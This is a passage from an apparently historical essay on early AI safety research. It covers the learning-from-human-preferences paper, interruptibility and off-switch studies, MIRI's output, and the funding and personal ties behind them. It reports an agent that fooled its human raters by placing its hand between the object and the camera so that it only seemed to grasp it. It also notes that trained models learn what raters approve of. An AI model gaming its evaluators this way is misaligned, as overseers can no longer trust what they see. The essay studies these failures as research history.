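If the totals are 2 and 1, exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(1) is about 2.72, so the probability is 7.39 / 10.11, or 73 percent. Only the gap between the totals matters, so totals of 12 and 11 also give 73 percent. A gap of 3 gives 95 percent. Chess ratings use the same principle. The difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

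The program trains the predictor by calculating a penalty for each choice the person makes, equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability the predictor assigned to that choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the person picks the first clip and 1.31 if the person picks the second. The program then adjusts the network to reduce the total penalty, so a choice that was assigned a low probability has more influence than one that was assigned a high probability.

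Christiano and colleagues adapted the formula because people sometimes press the wrong button, even when one clip is clearly better. They assumed that the person answers at random 10 percent of the time. This lowers the 73 percent in the example to 71 percent and limits the predicted probability of any choice to at most 95 percent.

They also trained three predictors on different random samples of the choices. The program drew ten times as many pairs of clips as it needed and showed the person the pairs for which their predictions differed most. On some tasks, this attempt to save effort did worse than choosing pairs at random.

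The paper describes its method as a special case of the game in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, one where the human can only state preferences. This is a fair description of the set-up, but the agent has none of the features that made the Berkeley game interesting for safety. It doesn't reason about why a person might be teaching it, and it treats the predicted reward as the goal rather than as evidence about it.

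### What the experiments found

The first experiments used tasks that already had a reward or a score, which the researchers hid from the agent but could use to measure how well it did. Paid contractors received a one- or two-sentence description of each task and compared several hundred to several thousand pairs of clips. A typical pair took them three to five seconds, so each experiment needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time.

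On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons nearly matched agents trained on the real reward, although their progress was less steady. For comparison, the researchers also replaced the person with a program that always preferred the clip with more real reward. Human choices ranged from half as useful as the program's to equally useful, except with a four-legged robot called Ant, where human feedback was clearly better. The instructions had asked people to prefer clips where the robot was upright, which turned out to help it learn.

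The seven Atari games were harder, even with 5,500 human comparisons for each:

| Game | Result |
|---|---|
| BeamRider, Pong | With 3,300 choices from the program, matched or came close to training on the score |
| Seaquest | With choices from the program, eventually came near the same level, but learned more slowly |
| Q*bert | The same with choices from the program, but with human choices the agent never passed the first level |
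| Space Invaders, Breakout | Improved a lot with choices from the program, but never matched training on the score |
| Enduro | Human choices beat training on the score |

In the driving game Enduro, the player scores by overtaking other cars. An agent that starts by acting at random rarely overtakes, so it gets almost no reward to learn from. People gave it credit for getting closer to the other cars, which helped it learn to overtake. Q*bert was harder for people to judge, since a clip of one or two seconds can be too confusing.

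The announcement by Leike and colleagues makes the result sound worse than the paper does, which is unusual for a company announcement. They wrote that the system "failed to work at all" on games such as Q*bert and Breakout, whereas the paper emphasises how much the agents improved on Breakout with artificial feedback.

The comparison between human and artificial feedback is uncertain because each result with human feedback comes from a single run, while the others are averages of three or five, and this kind of training varies a lot from run to run. An author also supplied the feedback for two of the robotics tasks because time was short. The results are good evidence that the method can work with a few hours of human effort, but they don't show exactly how much worse people are than a perfect judge.

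The researchers then tried behaviours that had no existing reward function. From about 900 choices, made in less than an hour, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips and land upright. It accumulated about 70 hours of simulated practice. OpenAI reported that writing a reward function by hand took two hours and produced a less elegant flip. Other agents learned to run on one leg, from 800 choices, and to drive level with other cars in Enduro, from about 1,300. The researchers gave all the feedback for these tasks themselves, so the results don't show that an untrained person could have done it.

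Two of the failures bear directly on safety. When people gave all their feedback at the start of training, the agent soon reached situations the predictor hadn't been trained on, and its predictions there were wrong. One Pong agent learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and hit the ball back and forth endlessly. Leike told Wiblin and Harris that neural networks are bad at detecting when their predictions are unreliable, so the predictor's confidence stayed high. Giving feedback throughout training largely fixed the problem.

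The other failure is harder to fix with more feedback, because the people giving it were fooled. A robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding it. OpenAI solved this case by adding thick white lines to the picture to help people judge depth. That worked because the researchers could see what had gone wrong. A more capable system might find tricks that nobody notices, and the paper doesn't propose a way to prevent this.

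### What a small group would have lacked

A university group could easily have afforded one Atari run. Christiano and colleagues estimated that a run took about a day on a rented machine with a single graphics processor and cost about $25. Five hours of human judgement cost about $36 at the American minimum wage.

The full set of experiments cost more, but probably wasn't prohibitively expensive. The Atari experiments compared human feedback, three amounts of artificial feedback and the real score, then tested five changes to the method, with three runs for almost everything except the human feedback. For seven games this comes to roughly 200 runs, or about $5,000 of computing. Abandoned experiments could have multiplied that several times. The $50,000 that FLI had recommended for Christiano's earlier project at Berkeley would have covered a bill of that size.

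Time was a bigger obstacle. On one machine, 200 day-long runs would take more than six months. OpenAI and DeepMind could do many runs at once, try out an idea one day, and change it the next.

They also had people who knew how to make these algorithms work. The robotics agents used trust region policy optimization, a training method John Schulman had developed at Berkeley before co-founding OpenAI. The Atari agents used a method from DeepMind. Both methods were public, as were OpenAI's robotics tasks and Google's software for building the networks. But deep reinforcement learning was unreliable, and small choices about settings could decide whether an agent learned anything. Even with all the software, a group without that experience could have failed for months without knowing why.

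An outside group would mainly have had trouble paying for experienced staff, because the market for them was very competitive and the paper took six authors and several contractors. Berkeley's machine learning groups could probably have done the work, since they had trained some of the people who had since joined OpenAI. The work would have been much harder for FHI or MIRI, which were small and employed mainly philosophers and mathematicians.

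### OpenAI's money

When OpenAI launched in December 2015, it announced that its backers had committed $1 billion and that it expected to spend only a tiny fraction of this in the next few years. Journalists and podcasters often treated the pledge as money OpenAI already had. For example, when the careers charity 80,000 Hours advertised its 2017 interview *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*, it wrote that OpenAI's researchers had "$1b at their disposal".

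OpenAI published some of its founders' emails in March 2024, after Musk sued it. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman had originally planned to raise $100 million, but Musk thought that figure would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending. He urged them to announce $1 billion and offered to cover whatever others did not provide. According to OpenAI, the nonprofit eventually raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else, or about $135 million in all, less than a seventh of the pledge.

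Musk's own figures are similar. In his first complaint, filed in February 2024, he said he gave more than $15 million in 2016 and nearly $20 million in 2017, more than any other donor in either year, and more than $44 million in total by 2020. He withdrew that suit and brought another in federal court, where his side later put the total at about $38 million. He and OpenAI disagreed much more about what it had promised him in return than about the amount. By either total, Musk was the largest source of OpenAI's money while Christiano and Amodei were working on the paper. He had also paid for most of FLI's 2015 grants.

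In 2017 OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing, about a quarter of its expenses. DeepMind's expenses that year were about $440 million, well over ten times OpenAI's total. OpenAI was still far richer than any nonprofit that worked only on AI safety.

Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI, published in March 2017, was for $30 million over three years. It was more than five times the launch grant for CHAI, and at $10 million a year it would have covered roughly a third of OpenAI's spending in 2017. OpenAI had first asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded by proposing general support, with its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joining OpenAI's board as part of the deal.

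Open Philanthropy said it expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership, especially the chance to influence OpenAI's approach to safety and governance, and that it was not mainly paying for research. It also disagreed with OpenAI's original emphasis on spreading AI widely as a protection against its dangers, which it thought might either reduce or increase the risks. On the grant page, it disclosed close personal ties to Amodei and Christiano.

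Open Philanthropy's grant can't be traced to the preferences paper, which acknowledges no grants. The grant became public after the project had started, and OpenAI could spend it on whatever it liked. OpenAI also had nearly $20 million from Musk that year, so it could probably have paid two or three researchers for a few months without Open Philanthropy. The grant may have mattered more for the safety team's later growth, but this can't be checked because the money wasn't tied to specific work.

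### Three reviews

NIPS published three reviews of the paper, and only one referee was firmly in favour. That referee called the problem important, the approach interesting and the experiments well conducted, and predicted that the paper would "get a lot of attention from the community". The referee still had questions, including how closely the learned reward matched the real one.

The second reviewer wrote three sentences, saying that the paper applies existing systems to much larger problems and calling the method "a trivially extension without any major difficulties" of earlier work. The third reviewer found the paper clear and technically sound but its contribution "rather incremental", and was reluctant to accept it if the main advance was just to use a neural network and move to harder tasks.

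Other researchers had already trained agents on human preferences, and Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that they followed the same basic approach. They described their key contribution as scaling it up. Earlier systems had controlled simple machines with four moving parts or relied on features that researchers designed by hand, and one of the most similar had never used feedback from a real person. The new agents had dozens of moving parts or learned from screen pixels. Earlier researchers had also asked people to compare whole performances, while Christiano and colleagues used short clips, which let them collect about a hundred times as many comparisons for less than ten times the human effort.

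The sceptics were right to call the work trivial if a paper has to contribute a new algorithm. But many researchers had believed that deep reinforcement learning would need too much human feedback to be practical, and the paper showed that they were wrong, which only experiments at that scale could have done.

The third referee also worried about a strange result. On the robotics tasks, agents trained on 1,400 artificial choices did slightly better than agents trained on the real reward, even though the choices contained only part of the information in that reward. The authors had suggested that the learned reward was easier to follow because it gave credit for behaviour that usually led to success, but this did not satisfy the referee. The published paper makes the result less impressive by adding a sentence, absent from the preprint, which says that the difference might also come from technical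 details such as the scale of the rewards. The addition was probably a response to this review.

None of the referees mentions safety, human values or either laboratory, although both laboratories had announced the paper by the time NIPS made its decisions. The referees had little reason to discuss safety, because the paper cites Bostrom and Russell in its second paragraph and returns to human values in its last, but almost everything in between is ordinary machine learning. Its authors saw safety research as part of machine learning. The blogger jefftk (2017), in *Conversation with Dario Amodei*, summarised Amodei's view that the most valuable safety research also helps with present problems and that people can do it like any other machine learning research. Leike similarly told Wiblin and Harris that AI and AI safety are not two different fields.

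### From backflips to chatbots

Christiano wanted to use the method on language models from the start. In mid-2017 he built a prototype with Alec Radford, also of OpenAI, but the language models of the time were too weak for the method to look promising. Irving, who joined OpenAI around then, started a larger team in 2018 and finished a first project in 2019. Christiano took over the team when Irving left. In a 2020 paper, Christiano, Amodei, Radford and others trained models to write summaries that people preferred.

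OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, made the problem more urgent. Schulman told the TalkRL podcast that he was amazed by how smart GPT-3 was but that it was hard to get it to do anything useful. It had learned to imitate text from the internet rather than to help its users. He described a procedure adapted from the earlier work on preferences. People first show the model how to do a task, and it learns to copy them. Other people then compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns from their choices, and reinforcement learning trains the language model on that reward. In 2022 OpenAI used this procedure to make GPT-3 follow instructions, in a paper by Schulman, Christiano, Leike and others, and then to train ChatGPT.

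The method is now usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, and Anthropic has used it to train Claude. In an interview with the Future of Life Institute, Amodei said that Anthropic's founders included people who had worked on the original preferences paper. Amodei and Brown were two of them.

The weaknesses carried over too. Schulman noticed that people often prefer longer answers, so a model trained on their choices becomes wordy unless the instructions tell raters to reward brevity. The model learns what people approve of, which may not be what they want, as happened with the robot hand in front of the camera.

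Safety researchers still disagree about whether the work made AI safer overall. Critics argue that it made chatbots commercially attractive and so drew billions of dollars into building more powerful systems. Christiano thinks ChatGPT would have been about as popular if OpenAI had only trained it on examples of good conversations. He also thinks researchers had to build the basic method before they could study how it fails.

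## Papers by authors outside these institutions

Researchers elsewhere wrote about the same problems without a Berkeley professor or anyone from a famous laboratory as a co-author, but each group had some other advantage. The Swiss authors worked at a well-known university and had public grants. MIRI had donors who worried about AI risk. The Australian group worked at a university and had a public grant and contacts at MIRI.

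### The Swiss paper on several machines at once

El Mahdi El Mhamdi, Rachid Guerraoui, Hadrien Hendrikx and Alexandre Maurer worked at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne. Their NIPS 2017 paper extended Orseau and Armstrong's work on interruptions to settings where several agents learn at the same time.

EPFL's *How can humans keep the upper hand on artificial intelligence?* gives the example of two self-driving cars on a road too narrow for passing. If the person in the front car often takes over and brakes, the car behind also learns from that, even though nobody has interrupted it, and may end up following too closely or driving too slowly.

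El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that this can happen with a very small game. Agents A and B each choose 0 or 1, and both earn 1 if their choices match and nothing if they don't. An operator keeps trying to make A play 0 and B play 1. Suppose B already prefers 1 and acts at random a fraction ε of the time. A earns a reward for playing 0 only when B also plays 0, and the chance of that is

(ε/2) × (1 − θ)

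where θ is again the chance that an interruption takes effect. With ε = 0.2, this is 10 percent if interruptions never work and 1 percent if θ is 0.9. What A learns about playing 0 therefore depends on how often somebody interrupts B. This is true even if A uses Q-learning, which was safe for an agent on its own.

Orseau and Armstrong required an interrupted agent to approach the best possible behaviour. That requirement is too strict for several agents, because each one keeps changing the others' surroundings and their behaviour may never settle. The Swiss definition requires only that every agent keep trying every action and that θ not affect how the agents' estimates change at each step. Q-learning agents can meet this definition if they see everyone's actions. Those that see only their own can meet it only if they get a signal whenever an operator interrupts any of them and discard what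 they observed at that step.

Maurer told EPFL's news service that the method would work even with the Terminator, but the paper covers only agents that keep a table of estimates, not agents that use neural networks. The published version concludes that safe interruptibility may be unachievable for agents that can't communicate.

In that version the authors acknowledge two public funders, the European Research Council and the Swiss National Science Foundation. The European money came from a grant that Guerraoui won in 2013, according to EPFL's announcement, *Guerraoui Rachid, Adversary-Oriented Computing*. The *Final Report Summary* on CORDIS, the European Union's research database, describes a project on networks of computers that keep working when some machines crash or send malicious messages, with machine learning as a further application. The grant is older than FLI's competition and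 had nothing to do with AI safety, although the authors similarly plan for the worst case, an operator who tries to interrupt every agent at every step.

The authors had AI risk in mind. They wrote that controlling an AI system takes more than an off switch, and they cited FLI's principles for AI research and a post on a forum for the kind of research MIRI does. Their paper has about as good a claim as *Inverse Reward Design* to be counted among the early safety papers at general conferences.

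The three reviews NIPS published are friendlier on the whole than those for the first Berkeley paper or the paper by OpenAI and DeepMind. One referee, who admitted to not being an expert, called the work "a solid theoretical investigation" and wanted NIPS to publish it. Another found it well motivated and mostly correct, but spotted a missing condition in a proof and pointed out that cars of different brands might not exchange information. The published version adds a remark, probably in response, that such cars would need common rules for communicating. The third referee found the extension interesting but the setting "very limited", and asked for experiments.

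None of the referees mentions EPFL or the funders. The paper is good evidence that a safety paper could get into NIPS without support from a famous AI laboratory or safety donors. It is weaker evidence that researchers with no standing in the field could do the same, because EPFL is one of Europe's leading technical universities and El Mhamdi and Guerraoui had a second paper at the same conference. That paper, *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017), studied how to train a model on many computers when some of them send wrong results.

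The Swiss authors may also have benefited indirectly from DeepMind's name. Their bibliography begins with three press stories about the "big red button", and two referees described the paper as an extension of an already published framework. By then, other researchers had persuaded a general conference that the problem was worth studying.

### MIRI's two routes

Unlike the Swiss group, MIRI had donors who funded safety work, but it was not part of a university. "Corrigibility", its 2015 paper with Armstrong, did not move from the workshop to a main conference track, and other researchers were still citing the workshop version two years later. "A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem", on players who learn to predict each other, appeared in the main track of UAI in 2016. MIRI's Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein wrote it with Jan Leike, who had trained in Marcus Hutter's group at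 the Australian National University.

Leike's background probably helped, since he knew the theory of universal agents and how to present it to referees. But the UAI paper solved an old problem that game theorists already recognised, while "Corrigibility" posed a new one and left it open, and that alone could explain the difference. It is also possible that MIRI never submitted "Corrigibility" to a main track.

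How the work was presented may also have mattered. In *Interruptibility*, Yudkowsky described interruptibility as the part of corrigibility that one sees "from a machine learning paradigm". Orseau and Armstrong published a paper on that part at UAI, though one of them worked at DeepMind.

MIRI explains its publication record by saying that it deliberately chose unusual questions. Soares (2016), MIRI's executive director, wrote in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews* that the institute expected to make more difference on problems that didn't suit the established methods of computer science. He thought some deep problems might turn out to be fairly easy and just "ill-suited to the standard methods". He called such problems "an awkward fit for academia" and said this was part of the reason for having a nonprofit work on them.

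By its own count, MIRI put out only ten papers directly related to its research agendas between January 2015 and March 2016. Its work from around that time ended up in quite different places:

| Work | Where it stood by September 2016 |
|---|---|
| "Corrigibility" | AAAI workshop, 2015 |
| "Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL" | Specialist conference on theorem proving, 2015 |
| "Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test" | Specialist conference on artificial general intelligence, 2016 |
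| "A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem" | UAI main track, 2016 |
| "Inductive Coherence" | Preprint |
| "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays" | Preprint |
| "Optimal Predictors" | Unpublished draft |

Soares's explanation fits this list, but so does a simpler one, that some of the papers weren't strong enough for a general conference. Open Philanthropy tried to find out how good the papers were.

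### What Open Philanthropy's reviewers thought

In 2016 Open Philanthropy was considering a grant to MIRI of about $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers. It asked MIRI for its best recent results and chose to concentrate on work by newer staff, partly to avoid older work that Paul Christiano, one of its advisers, might have co-written. The technical advisers who took part were Christiano, Dario Amodei, Jacob Steinhardt and Christopher Olah. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student were outside reviewers. Daniel Dewey, by then at Open Philanthropy, separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda.

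The five results did not include the UAI paper, although MIRI had suggested it. Four of the five were about "logical uncertainty", the problem of giving sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that are too hard to check. For example, someone who has seen many digits of π should think a distant digit is as likely to be 3 as 5, even though that digit is already fixed. "Asymptotic Convergence" deals with such patterns. "Inductive Coherence" deals with logical connections between statements, such as the rule that the probabilities of two incompatible statements can't add up to more than 1.

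Soares quotes one outside reviewer of "Inductive Coherence" who called MIRI's researchers "smart guys" with "no real computer science sensibilities". This reviewer was enthusiastic about the general area but not about the problems MIRI had picked, and admitted reading its other papers only quickly. A second reviewer was "not extremely impressed". Reviewers also wanted natural examples and worried that the algorithm would take far too long to run. Soares agreed about the examples, but replied that MIRI was looking for a theory of ideal reasoning, so a very slow algorithm still counted as progress.

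The paper on theorem proving got a much better review. It concerns a program that installs a new version of itself only after checking a proof that the new version is safe. Gödel showed that a consistent and sufficiently powerful logical system can't prove its own consistency, so the program can't simply trust a successor that uses the same logic. Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar got around this by making a slightly stronger assumption for each additional generation of the program. In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), the outside reviewer called the paper "exceptionally well-written" and estimated that about 20 people in the world could start such a project immediately. The reviewer also noted that Fallenstein and Kumar hadn't yet tried the method on a real program.

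Kumar was a major contributor to the proof software that the paper used. This paper and the UAI paper were both in established fields, and each had a co-author who already knew the field well. Two papers are weak evidence, but they suggest that MIRI's difficulty had more to do with a lack of experience in a subject than with the institute's name.

The internal reviewers disagreed about whether the theorem-proving paper mattered for safety. One thought it was about as promising as other research proposals they had seen, including those submitted to FLI. Another was impressed by the logic but "really unexcited about this as safety research", because they thought future AI would probably not reason by proving theorems.

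Overall, Open Philanthropy found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". It compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision, and its advisers thought a supervised student would have done substantially more. If the advisers were right, a university's supervision is more useful to researchers than its prestige, because an experienced supervisor can tell them which problems are worth their time and how others will read the result.

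These judgements are limited because the reviewers knew they were reading MIRI's papers, unlike referees at a conference that hides authors' names, and because five results are a small sample. MIRI had also predicted that the reviewers would be unimpressed. Soares put the chance that outside reviewers would think the paper good on its own at 20 percent for "Inductive Coherence" and 8 percent for "Asymptotic Convergence". He thought the interesting thing was how hard it was to combine the two papers' methods, a difficulty that had led MIRI to a better, still unpublished result. But the prediction doesn't help much in judging the work, because reviewers would also have been unimpressed by mediocre work.

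Open Philanthropy settled on a one-year grant of $500,000 to MIRI, awarded in August 2016 (Good Ventures, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*). It gave three reasons for making a grant despite its doubts: it might have misjudged the research, MIRI had written about value alignment as early as 2001, and MIRI's senior staff had spent a lot of time on the review. MIRI (2016) called the grant its largest so far. The sum was substantial for an organisation that had spent $1.65 million in 2015.

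That same month, Berkeley's new centre got more than twice as much per year, for five years. That grant rested largely on Stuart Russell's reputation, whereas 12 people had reviewed MIRI's work. The difference is partly reasonable, since other academics had been judging Russell's research for decades and few people were qualified to judge MIRI's. Still, academic standing clearly mattered to Open Philanthropy, which also worried that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had made some mainstream researchers reluctant to work on AI risk. It nevertheless increased its support for MIRI in 2017, to $3.75 million over three years.

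### The Australian group

Marcus Hutter, who devised the universal agent AIXI, led a group at the Australian National University that also worked on safety. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) took up the Berkeley group's question of when a robot should let a person switch it off. Three of the paper's five authors, including Hutter, were at the Australian National University, and the other two were at Linköping University in Sweden.

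They objected to two assumptions in the Berkeley analysis of human error: that the robot's beliefs follow a bell curve, and that people's mistakes follow one particular formula. They replaced an unreliable human with a rational one who sometimes wants the opposite of what is good for them. This makes the situation an ordinary game between rational players, and the robot needs only five numbers to make its choice:

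- how likely the action is to be good
- how much it gains on average if it is good
- how much it loses on average if it is bad
- how often the human decides correctly about a good action
- how often the human decides correctly about a bad one

Suppose a robot estimates that an action has a 0.6 chance of gaining 10 and a 0.4 chance of losing 10. If the human allows 90 percent of good actions and 30 percent of bad ones, waiting for the human is worth 0.6 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.3 × 10 = 4.2. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, so the robot should wait.

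This covers many more cases than the Berkeley formula and is easier to use. It is also a smaller advance, since it amounts to averaging over four possibilities in a game that somebody else invented.

The paper began at a MIRIx workshop, one of a series of small meetings that MIRI sponsored for researchers elsewhere. The authors acknowledge a grant from the Australian Research Council, a public funder, which paid for part of the work. The paper appeared at the 2017 conference on artificial general intelligence, a specialist meeting.

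The group had sent other safety papers there the year before. MIRI's June 2016 newsletter lists three, about agents that can rewrite their own goals (also from a MIRIx workshop), agents that might prefer to be shut down, and agents that tamper with their own reward. The group could get into general conferences too, as Hutter had co-written the theoretical paper that won Leike the student prize at UAI that summer. It may have sent its safety work to the meeting where more people already cared about both universal agents and long-term risk.

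### The missing rejections

| Paper | Institutions | Known funding | Venue | Public reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss paper on several agents | EPFL | European Research Council; Swiss National Science Foundation | NIPS main track | Three |
| "Corrigibility" | MIRI; FHI | MIRI's donors, for its three staff authors | AAAI workshop | None |
| Grain of truth paper | MIRI; Leike from the Australian National University | FLI grant to Fallenstein | UAI main track | None |
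| Australian off-switch analysis | Linköping; Australian National University | Australian Research Council | Specialist conference | None |

The two papers on the off switch are the closest to a matched pair. They use the same game and similar mathematics, but Berkeley's appeared at IJCAI and the Australian one at a specialist conference. However, the Australian paper was a follow-up, and its authors may not have submitted it to a general conference. Measuring the effect of an affiliation would require knowing which safety papers the conferences rejected and who wrote them.

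Information about rejected safety papers is mostly unavailable because NIPS published reviews only for papers it accepted. In 2016 it rejected 1,857 submissions, more than three for every one it accepted. If NIPS accepted safety papers at the average rate, the three well-known papers and the Swiss one would imply about 13 rejections. The real number of rejected papers could be much lower, because these authors were probably stronger than average and a paper rejected twice would count twice.

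Authors seldom announce rejections, and the most likely one on record is "Trial without Error". Evans labelled it a NIPS 2017 submission in the slides *Learning Human Preferences Safely and Efficiently*, but the conference proceedings contain no paper with that title. NIPS probably rejected it, unless the authors withdrew it. The project had a person watch a learning agent and block dangerous actions, and then trained a program to imitate that person. Evans worked at Oxford, and the collaborators named in the slides came from Oxford, Stanford, Brown, Toronto, MIT and DeepMind.

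## The people and funders the projects shared

A company salary, a grant to a researcher and a grant to the researcher's institute can all support the same paper. The table lists these sources separately for the five papers and for two comparison papers: the Swiss one from EPFL, and *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016), which Leike wrote with two MIRI researchers. A dagger marks money that the paper does not mention.

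| Paper | Company salary | Grant to an author | Grant to an institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safely Interruptible Agents | DeepMind | Tamas fellowship† | FLI, to the Oxford–Cambridge centre† |
| Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning | None | FLI; US defence research; NSF fellowship | CHAI; Berkeley Deep Drive |
| The Off-Switch Game | OpenAI (Abbeel) | FLI; NSF faculty award; NSF fellowship | CHAI and Open Philanthropy; Berkeley Deep Drive |
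| Inverse Reward Design | OpenAI (Abbeel) | FLI; US Air Force; NSF fellowship | CHAI and Open Philanthropy |
| Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences | OpenAI; DeepMind | None known | Elon Musk, Open Philanthropy and others, to OpenAI† |
| Swiss paper on several agents | None | European Research Council; Swiss National Science Foundation | None known |
| Grain of truth paper | None | FLI, to Fallenstein† | MIRI's donors† |

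The sorting is partly a guess for the Berkeley papers, which list the defence agencies without identifying who held the funding. Authors also change their acknowledgements between versions. El Mhamdi and colleagues named no funder in their preprint and added the two European funders later.

Public research money and company salaries each appear in four of the seven rows, alongside donors who cared about AI risk. No funder appears in all seven. FLI comes closest. Three papers acknowledge it, and FLI claims two more in its own lists.

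Musk connects more of the papers than any institution does. He gave $6 million of the roughly $7.2 million in FLI's 2015 round and was OpenAI's largest donor in 2016 and 2017, so his money probably reached people behind all five main papers, though he isn't thanked in any of them. The connection is weakest for "Safely Interruptible Agents", where it depends on FLI's claim that its centre grant supported the paper.

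The authors shared more colleagues than funders. Christiano and his co-authors thanked Orseau, Krakovna and Owain Evans for reading drafts. Leike and the MIRI researchers thanked Marcus Hutter and his doctoral student Tom Everitt. Everitt and Hutter then wrote *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) with three DeepMind researchers, and thanked Leike and MIRI's Jessica Taylor for comments. At Berkeley, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cited Evans's paper on imperfect human choices and an OpenAI blog post by Dario Amodei and Jack Clark on badly written reward functions.

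### Four careers

Jan Leike worked in each of the table's settings within about a year. He told the Future of Life Institute that he became interested in the safety of very capable AI through online reading around 2012, while working on software verification during a master's degree. He then did a doctorate under Hutter at the Australian National University. In 2016 he joined the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which relied largely on grants and donations, and within months he moved to DeepMind. He went to OpenAI in 2021 and to Anthropic in 2024.

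His thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), includes the result he had worked out with MIRI. AIXI considers every world that a computer could simulate, but no computer could simulate AIXI itself, so AIXI cannot consider a world containing a second such agent. Leike and his co-authors avoided this problem with "reflective oracles", imaginary devices that answer questions about what a program will do, even if that program consults the same oracle. The oracle may answer at random where any definite answer would contradict itself. An ideal learner with such an oracle can consider worlds that contain other learners as powerful as itself.

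Paul Christiano had ties to MIRI and two safety funders before he published the preferences paper. He helped invent reflective oracles, and in 2015 he published two papers on them with MIRI's Fallenstein and Taylor. That year FLI recommended a $50,000 grant for him at Berkeley. He was advising Open Philanthropy by 2016 and started full time at OpenAI in 2017.

Amodei helped Open Philanthropy, the field's largest donor, read the first-round FLI applications in the spring of 2015. He moved from Baidu to Google Brain later that year, and to OpenAI in 2016. While at Google he was the first author of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", the best-known list of what safety researchers should work on, published in June 2016. Its other authors were Christopher Olah, Jacob Steinhardt, Christiano, John Schulman and Dan Mané. Amodei, Olah, Steinhardt and Christiano also advised Open Philanthropy on whom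 to fund, and were the technical advisers who reviewed MIRI's work for it that year.

Stuart Russell, who stayed at Berkeley throughout, sat on FLI's scientific advisory board, won one of its grants in 2015, led the Berkeley part of the Leverhulme centre from that December and launched CHAI in August 2016. He is also an author of all three Berkeley papers. In 2019, Leike called him "one of the few computer science professors" seriously engaging with long-term questions, and said he didn't know why more people weren't making the same arguments. If there were so few candidates, funders choosing independently could easily have picked the same people.

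### The ties that Open Philanthropy disclosed

In its 2015 write-up of the grant to FLI, GiveWell listed relationships between its own staff and people on the other side of the competition:

- Daniel Dewey of FHI was "highly involved" in administering the competition. He was a friend and former colleague of Nick Beckstead, a GiveWell analyst who took part in the decision to add money.
- Beckstead had worked at FHI and was still a research associate there. Five applicants were also current or former FHI staff or associates.
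- MIRI was behind two proposals. Its former executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, now worked for GiveWell. His successor, Nate Soares, shared a house with two GiveWell analysts, Helen Toner and Ben Hoffman.
- The Centre for Effective Altruism, where Beckstead was a trustee, was behind two more.
- One applicant was a long-time GiveWell donor. Another was a friend of several staff members and a paid scientific adviser to Open Philanthropy, a description that fits Christiano.

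GiveWell attributed much of this to the overlap between its staff and the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Many members of the movement worried about AI risk and knew each other socially.

The list covers only GiveWell's side. Dewey's role looks more awkward from FHI's side, because he was an FHI researcher helping to run a competition in which FHI led the winning bid for the largest grant, $1.5 million. Russell and Bostrom, who led two of the winning teams, sat on FLI's scientific advisory board, as did Musk. A review panel made the decisions, and these ties don't show that anyone improperly influenced them. But an applicant from outside this circle would have had reason to ask how FLI handled the ties.

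The OpenAI grant of March 2017 involved closer ties. Amodei and Christiano worked at OpenAI and were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy, as Open Philanthropy (2017) disclosed. Both shared a house with Karnofsky, OpenAI's new board member, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

Open Philanthropy wanted to work closely with a company or laboratory that was trying to build transformative AI, and it judged OpenAI and DeepMind to be the best candidates. It wrote on the grant page, outside the section on disclosures, that it based this judgement "in large part on the views of our technical advisors". At least two of those advisers worked for one of the candidates, though Open Philanthropy also consulted other laboratories and safety organisations. The judgement was reasonable in 2017 and looks better now, but advisers without a stake in the answer would have made it more convincing.

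Open Philanthropy treated the informal relationships partly as an advantage, because they would help the two organisations talk to each other. It argues similarly in its *Relationship Disclosure Policy* that refusing every grant with a personal connection would mean missing some of its best opportunities.

In August 2017 Open Philanthropy generally stopped publishing disclosures of its staff's ties to grantees. It also removed most of the old ones from its website, keeping a few that people had already discussed publicly or that readers needed in order to understand a grant. It wanted to protect the privacy of staff and grantees, and it had changed its mind about which information was important to publish. Staff still have to report their ties internally, and those who decide on a grant consider these ties before deciding. Under later rules, staff who investigate grants are asked to list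 family, partners, close friends, former employers and mentors, and to update the list at least once a year. The legal team then works out which conflicts require action.

As a result, the lack of a disclosure on a grant page isn't evidence that there was no tie. Beckstead investigated the $3.75 million that Good Ventures gave MIRI in October 2017, two months after the change. Dewey had moved to Open Philanthropy by 2016, and in July 2017 he investigated a $403,890 grant for work with CHAI, according to Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*. He had helped Russell draft FLI's research priorities two years earlier.

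Karnofsky and Daniela Amodei later married. In 2021 she and her brother co-founded Anthropic. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune pays for Open Philanthropy's grants, invested in its first large funding round, of $124 million. All of this happened after Open Philanthropy made the OpenAI grant, but it helps explain why critics still bring the grant up.

### Did a small circle set the agenda?

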